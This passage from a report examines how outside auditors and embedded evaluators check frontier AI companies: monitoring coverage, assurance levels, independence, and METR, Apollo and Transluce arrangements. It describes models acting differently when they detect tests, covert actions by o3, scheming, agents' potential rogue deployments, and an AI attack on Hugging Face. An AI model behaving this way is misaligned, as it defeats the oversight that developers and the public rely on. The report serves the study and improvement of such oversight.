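The auditor first has to define the terms in the claim. "Internal use" might mean only staff chats, or it might include programming agents, automated tests and researchers who load a checkpoint directly onto a server. "Monitor" might mean storing a transcript, scanning it with a classifier or having a person read what the classifier flags. A claim precise enough to check would be "From 1 July to 30 September, an automated monitor scanned every session in which our staff or software ran this model, within 24 hours."

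If a vendor claims that its monitors scan every session in time, one session scanned late or not at all would disprove the claim. The vendor and the auditor should agree on what would disprove it before anyone looks at the data. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can reinterpret them after seeing the results.

Next, the auditor and the company agree on access. The auditor needs the monitor's log, a separate record of where the model ran (such as the logs of the software that assigns jobs to processors), and permission to interview the engineers. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company.

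Sampling sessions from the monitor's log is nearly worthless here, because every session in that log has been through the monitor. The auditor has to sample from the separate record instead. If the auditor draws 300 sessions from that record and finds all of them in the monitor's log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of recorded sessions. But the claim was that the monitor covered every session, and with a million recorded sessions it could still have missed almost 10,000. Having a computer compare the two complete lists would be better.

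Some sessions might be in neither list, for instance if a researcher ran the model on a machine outside the normal system. The auditor could add up the processor time recorded in the logs and compare it with the total the company used. This accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors doing less thorough audits to take claims about computing use largely on trust. Asking engineers which machines they use might reveal a gap sooner. Records are easy to overlook, as Anthropic found in its first search for Claude's break-ins.

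A full match would show that the monitor scanned the sessions, but not that it would detect anything wrong in them. To test that, the auditor could plant harmless sessions that imitate forbidden behaviour and count how many the monitor flags.

If the comparison finds 40 unscanned sessions out of 1.2 million, the claim is false as written, although the monitor covered more than 99.99% of recorded use. The auditor should report both facts and anything the 40 sessions had in common, because 40 scattered failures are much less worrying than 40 sessions by one team that had switched the monitor off. The auditor should also state that the finding depends on the job records being complete.

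The published report should give the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company may correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections go into the audit record. The board gets the full report, but the public may get only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

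The auditor has to return when the facts change, for example when the company opens a new data centre or gives staff a new agent. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. They suggest reviewing governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, also lists outside developments that call for a new test, such as a newly discovered way around safeguards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with monitoring of internal agents among the first subjects.

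### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would build the whole assessment around such claims. The developer makes specific safety claims, and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. The principles concern scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things that a developer should be able to claim with confidence:

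1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. One recorded attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but finding none means little unless the company monitors all internal use. The claim about tests depends on what counts as "strong". Ordinary records can't show whether someone would detect subversive reasoning, so an evaluator would have to produce examples of it and see whether the company's systems caught them.

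Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo's staff are to examine the same four areas inside OpenAI, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### What each kind of access can reveal

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 could only send queries and read the answers, as any customer can. The table shows what further access adds.

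| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | How the model responds to the evaluator's tests | Abilities that safeguards hide, and behaviour that changes outside tests |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards work in the live service |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test or planned to deceive | Anything it didn't write down |
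| Weights and internal activations | Signs of deception or test awareness that are absent from the text | How training produced them |
| Earlier checkpoints and training data | Whether bad behaviour appeared during training, and whether training rewarded it | How staff responded |
| Documents and decision records | What the company decided, and its stated reasons | Whether people follow the documents |
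| Staff | How the work is really done | What people don't know or won't say |

Auditors "need access to people, primarily", according to Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none.

Developers worry that an audit will expose their secrets, and the right protection depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a sentence, such as a detail of the training method. The developer can protect bulk data by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Network controls can't protect a short secret once an evaluator has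 learned it, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator can also send its tests to the developer and get back only the results, but then it can't follow up on anything odd and has to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with more time and access than the one before:

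| Level | Time | Typical access | Confidence | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, safeguards on and off, a few documents and interviews | No glaring problems in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, computing and incident records, staff in several departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
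| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Auditors would quickly detect even deliberate cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion |

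For the monitoring claim, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly read the policy and interview a few people. An AAL-2 auditor could compare samples of the logs. Only an auditor at AAL-3 or higher could rule out substantial use on machines missing from the records.

Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

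They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also call for public tracking of audit quality, a body to oversee auditors, accreditation, and legal protection for good-faith testing. Their other recommendations are clearer insurance cover, audit requirements in government purchasing, and research and early trials for the higher levels.

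The assurance level measures confidence in the verdict, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The paper describes the levels as preliminary, and many of its contributors work for organisations that test AI or insure against its risks, which would gain from more auditing. Still, the scheme makes it harder to present three weeks of queries as a thorough investigation.

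### Independence and payment

In financial auditing, the company under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor that worked only for frontier developers that all paid equal fees would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough such companies.

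A ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still fear losing the next contract over an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, asks for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering findings. It would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with frontier AI companies.

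Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Apollo Research doesn't let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues would strictly ban equity only for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose their holdings, because so many experts own shares in AI companies that a complete ban might leave too few auditors.

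The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could close these gaps by asking more questions. His objection about future access is harder to address, because evaluators have a reason to be lenient as long as the developer decides who gets access next time, and disclosing this doesn't remove that reason.

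An evaluator also needs to be free to choose its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors help confirm that a developer's internal tests are effective and its findings robust. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria as well. Rechecking the developer's tests is useful, but an auditor who does only that will probably miss whatever those tests left out.

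### Qualifications and liability

Accountants qualify through exams and supervised work, but AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. Few organisations could staff such a team alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biosecurity, and take responsibility for the whole result. They also propose accreditation and an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

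The threat of penalties discourages careless audits, but it might also lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most, for fear of being sued. Audit firms are usually far smaller than the developers they examine, and a developer might sue over an honest finding that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow good practice, but keep either the developer or the auditor liable for any harm. They oppose giving developers broad immunity in exchange for shallow audits.

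Insurers could reward thorough audits by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models. The paper cites a standard proposed by AIUC, an AI insurance company, as an example. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC.

People can misunderstand an audit even when the auditor is qualified and well paid. Financial auditors don't promise that a clean audit rules out fraud, but many people believe it does. Readers could easily misread an AAL-1 report the same way, since an auditor at that level largely takes the company's statements at face value.

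### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test, which weakens any conclusion an auditor draws from its answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send queries would have recorded the 13.2% rate and could not have found the higher one.

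Auditors who read only a model's reasoning probably miss most cases in which the model is aware of being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's reasoning mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. A newer method, which translates activations into words, found such signs 16% of the time. These methods can also make mistakes, so the true rate is uncertain.

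Anthropic has also suppressed the activity linked to test awareness in two models, and certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tool. Apollo's business is evaluation, so it stands to gain from deeper access, but the o3 experiment supports its case because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

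Models may also change their answers depending on who is asking. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, and newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the user. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor could reasonably run tests and also sample real use to check whether the tests were realistic.

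Evidence about a company's practices is less affected by models that behave well only during tests. For example, a model's behavior during a test doesn't change whether 40 sessions are missing from the monitor's log.

### One checkpoint, one date

Most outside tests have examined the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, according to Apollo, the signs of scheming may have disappeared. Halfway through training, a model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers, and later learn to hide it. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders also test earlier checkpoints, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that keeps training away troubling reasoning may teach the model to conceal it, even if each fix is sensible. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet seen a model that schemes persistently outside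 an experiment. These checks could run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release.

An audit also becomes outdated after release as the developer changes system prompts, filters and the rules that route requests between models. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical fingerprints to check that the deployed model is the one they examined, although these tests can miss a slightly altered copy. If the auditor also published a hash of the audited weights, the agency could compare it with any proof or attestation that came with a particular answer.

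## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Because audits go out of date quickly, some outside evaluators want to work inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. They are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Most of the resulting reports are still to come, but METR has published several assessments that drew on information customers can't see.

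### METR's pilot with four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also used its own tests, public material and the results of an exercise that probed Anthropic's monitoring from inside. The assessment covered the month to 16 March 2026 and looked at each company as a whole, including its use of models not sold to customers.

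METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). METR found weaknesses in monitoring and concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change considerably within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

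This conclusion was cautious, but it gave outsiders new information. The companies also had less power over the text than in earlier evaluations. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. All received a draft a week before publication.

METR acknowledges the limits of this process. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR mentioned redactions (information a company had it remove) only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, it also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.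 These may have been reasonable concessions to get four rivals to take part, but a buyer choosing between them can't learn from the report whose monitoring is better.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Its six members use company computers and desks and have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

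Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). That is a real change from METR's previous terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

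Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as partners. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail, and the table compares them with Apollo's and with those of METR's team at Anthropic.

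| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, six people | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
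| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unwelcome | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

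Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment described below, but it did accept free tokens. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will get Transluce's findings without redactions, so someone outside management can compare the full report with the public one. This matters because Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and may publish nothing about it. METR's recourse at Anthropic is more public, since it can tell readers when redactions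 have damaged the evidence for a finding.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo regards the right to explain such conditions publicly as essential to the pilot.

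METR's planned work at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic but would examine one subject in depth. It would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR would set its own priorities within that run, test checkpoints from different stages and read the records of OpenAI's monitors, partly to find failures that the company's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of the monitors.

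Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. It could make the models safer, but an outsider shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

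The most complete report to come from inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from using AI in the research. If AI models greatly speed up the building of their successors, a company's abilities could grow faster than its safeguards, and the public might not hear about it until the next product launch.

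The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly six months of one person's time. METR held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, so the assessment relies on Anthropic having measured their performance correctly.

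The main published evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated the ratio of how fast scores rose after October 2025 to how fast they rose before. For example, if the rate went from 10 points a year to 19, the ratio would be 1.9. Outsiders can plot a similar trend, but only with the models they know about. METR could include unreleased models and date each from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

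| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'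 are.

The unreleased models matter to the result. From public models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this argument fails once the internal models are on the chart. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

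Measuring the increase was easier than finding its cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the 80% a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

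The interviews help explain why. One researcher used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That was right, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for a training run and then fail.

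### Public and private versions of one claim

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had already publicly described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and that the company then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

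METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two". The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close to two the company thought the speedup was. They did have some warning. According to Benzinga (2026), the public report also said that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment and that its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

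METR's headline figure of "about twice" doesn't disprove Anthropic's public claim, because it covers every cause, including hiring, while Anthropic was estimating only how much AI sped up its research. If AI was responsible for 80% of a doubling, its effect was somewhat less than a factor of two.

A small difference in wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

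METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's size and questions. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

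Inside access can reveal errors and omissions like these. An outsider who reran every public benchmark would not have found the miscounted answer or learned about the private estimate.

### What the redactions leave

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

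Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its risk policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument has some force, since a report about the danger of faster AI progress would defeat its purpose if it helped other companies speed up. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Brinsa reports that METR also warned that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

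The published benchmark analysis alone supports an increase in pace of at least 10% and perhaps nearly threefold, depending on which of METR's alternative assumptions is used. Anyone can dispute those assumptions, but narrowing the range to "about twice", and then forming a view of the risk, required evidence the public can't see. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might slow the pace again. Readers therefore have little besides METR's word on whether the acceleration will continue.

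There are reasons to give METR's word some weight. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed that its team was not unanimous. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. But that also means another competent team might have read the same evidence differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access for embedded evaluators in general. A second evaluator could repeat METR's analysis under the same secrecy terms, which would show readers whether the conclusion holds up without requiring Anthropic to reveal anything more.

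Others want the evidence itself. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If so, wider access alone won't be enough. METR could at least check the number in "Not yet by a factor of 2", but it had to work out which measure the number referred to.

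### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Altman made his promise on 12 September, after an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face had alarmed the field. The November terms were much narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce must ask for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part.

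Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

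OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

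Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and calls the partners credible, but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge in the announcement.

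He is right about the pledge, because these terms are not "employee-like". The pilots could still produce valuable findings. If all six Apollo staff work full-time for the four months, they will put in nearly four times the effort METR put into its assessment at Anthropic, and METR will see training records that outsiders have rarely been able to study. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If its terms are no better, it will be hard to keep explaining the limits as those of a first attempt.

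### Independence, staff and authority

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised, but it has drawn harsher criticism. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check and gives three main reasons.

One concern is independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also notes that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which the companies sell. METR confirms that it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to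 Gyges, METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but concedes there is no proof.

The reviews described above are the best evidence that evaluators working inside a company don't just try to please it. METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that its August wording was less informative than it could have been. Yet METR also admits that working relationships influenced what it put in the four-company report. Social ties could have the same effect without anyone noticing. Financial auditors have conflict-of-interest rules so that readers don't have to guess whether such ties affected an audit.

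Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to hire, but even a much larger METR could not watch everything Anthropic does. Six people can investigate a few well-chosen questions thoroughly, but their silence on other matters does not imply approval.

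The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't send its regulator away, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR can't order the company to do anything. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. That concession gives METR some influence, because Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But METR still lacks a regulator's powers, so the comparison with bank supervisors is overstated. Authority matters less to someone who reads METR's reports for information than to someone who hopes the reports will restrain the company, because a finding can be correct even if METR can't enforce it.

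### Whether anyone checks the model on sale

None of the announced assessments is designed to check whether customers receive the same model the evaluators examined. OpenAI describes its pilots as focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's work on research speed used records of models, including some that Anthropic had never released, and METR's four-company report covered agents inside the companies.

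Transluce's terms provide for tests, transcripts and documents, but not for comparing the tested version with the one on OpenAI's public servers. This gap matters most for Transluce because everything it publishes will be about released models, and readers will apply its findings to the OpenAI model they use.

Embedded evaluators would therefore help the government agency with the disputed summary with only part of its problem. They can tell the agency whether the developer's safety report is honest and well argued, and perhaps whether the developer overlooked a danger. They have not yet tried to check whether that report applies to the machine that summarised the licence application.

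Evaluators working inside AI companies are in a good position to check which model is being served. An evaluator with broad access could hash the weights it tested, compare that hash with the files loaded on randomly chosen production servers, and repeat the comparison after each release. It would need to publish only the hash and the result, so the usual reason for redaction would hardly apply.

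This check would cover only the servers that the evaluator could reach. Customers also buy Claude through Amazon and Google, which would have to cooperate, and a reseller could swap the model afterwards. A random inspection would show only what the servers held on the day of the inspection. To link the tested weights to one answer from last March, the agency would still need a proof or a signed record made at the time.

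## Evidence for government and critical infrastructure use

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks on AI companies, mostly of how they manage risk. Few of the new rules cover which model a customer is actually using. The closest US rules are purchasing terms that took effect in October 2026. They give agencies some rights to test a system, be told about changes and see records.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

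On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both sell other companies' models through their clouds.

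Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
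4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates at first. The government's Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the companies agreed to the following timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to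 have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. One company could satisfy the accord with a few weeks of queries and interviews (the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose), and another with years of continuous access.

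An agency buying from one of the six companies can get some of the missing information by asking who the auditor was, what the audit covered and left out, and what other business the auditor has with the company.

### Early testing under the June executive order

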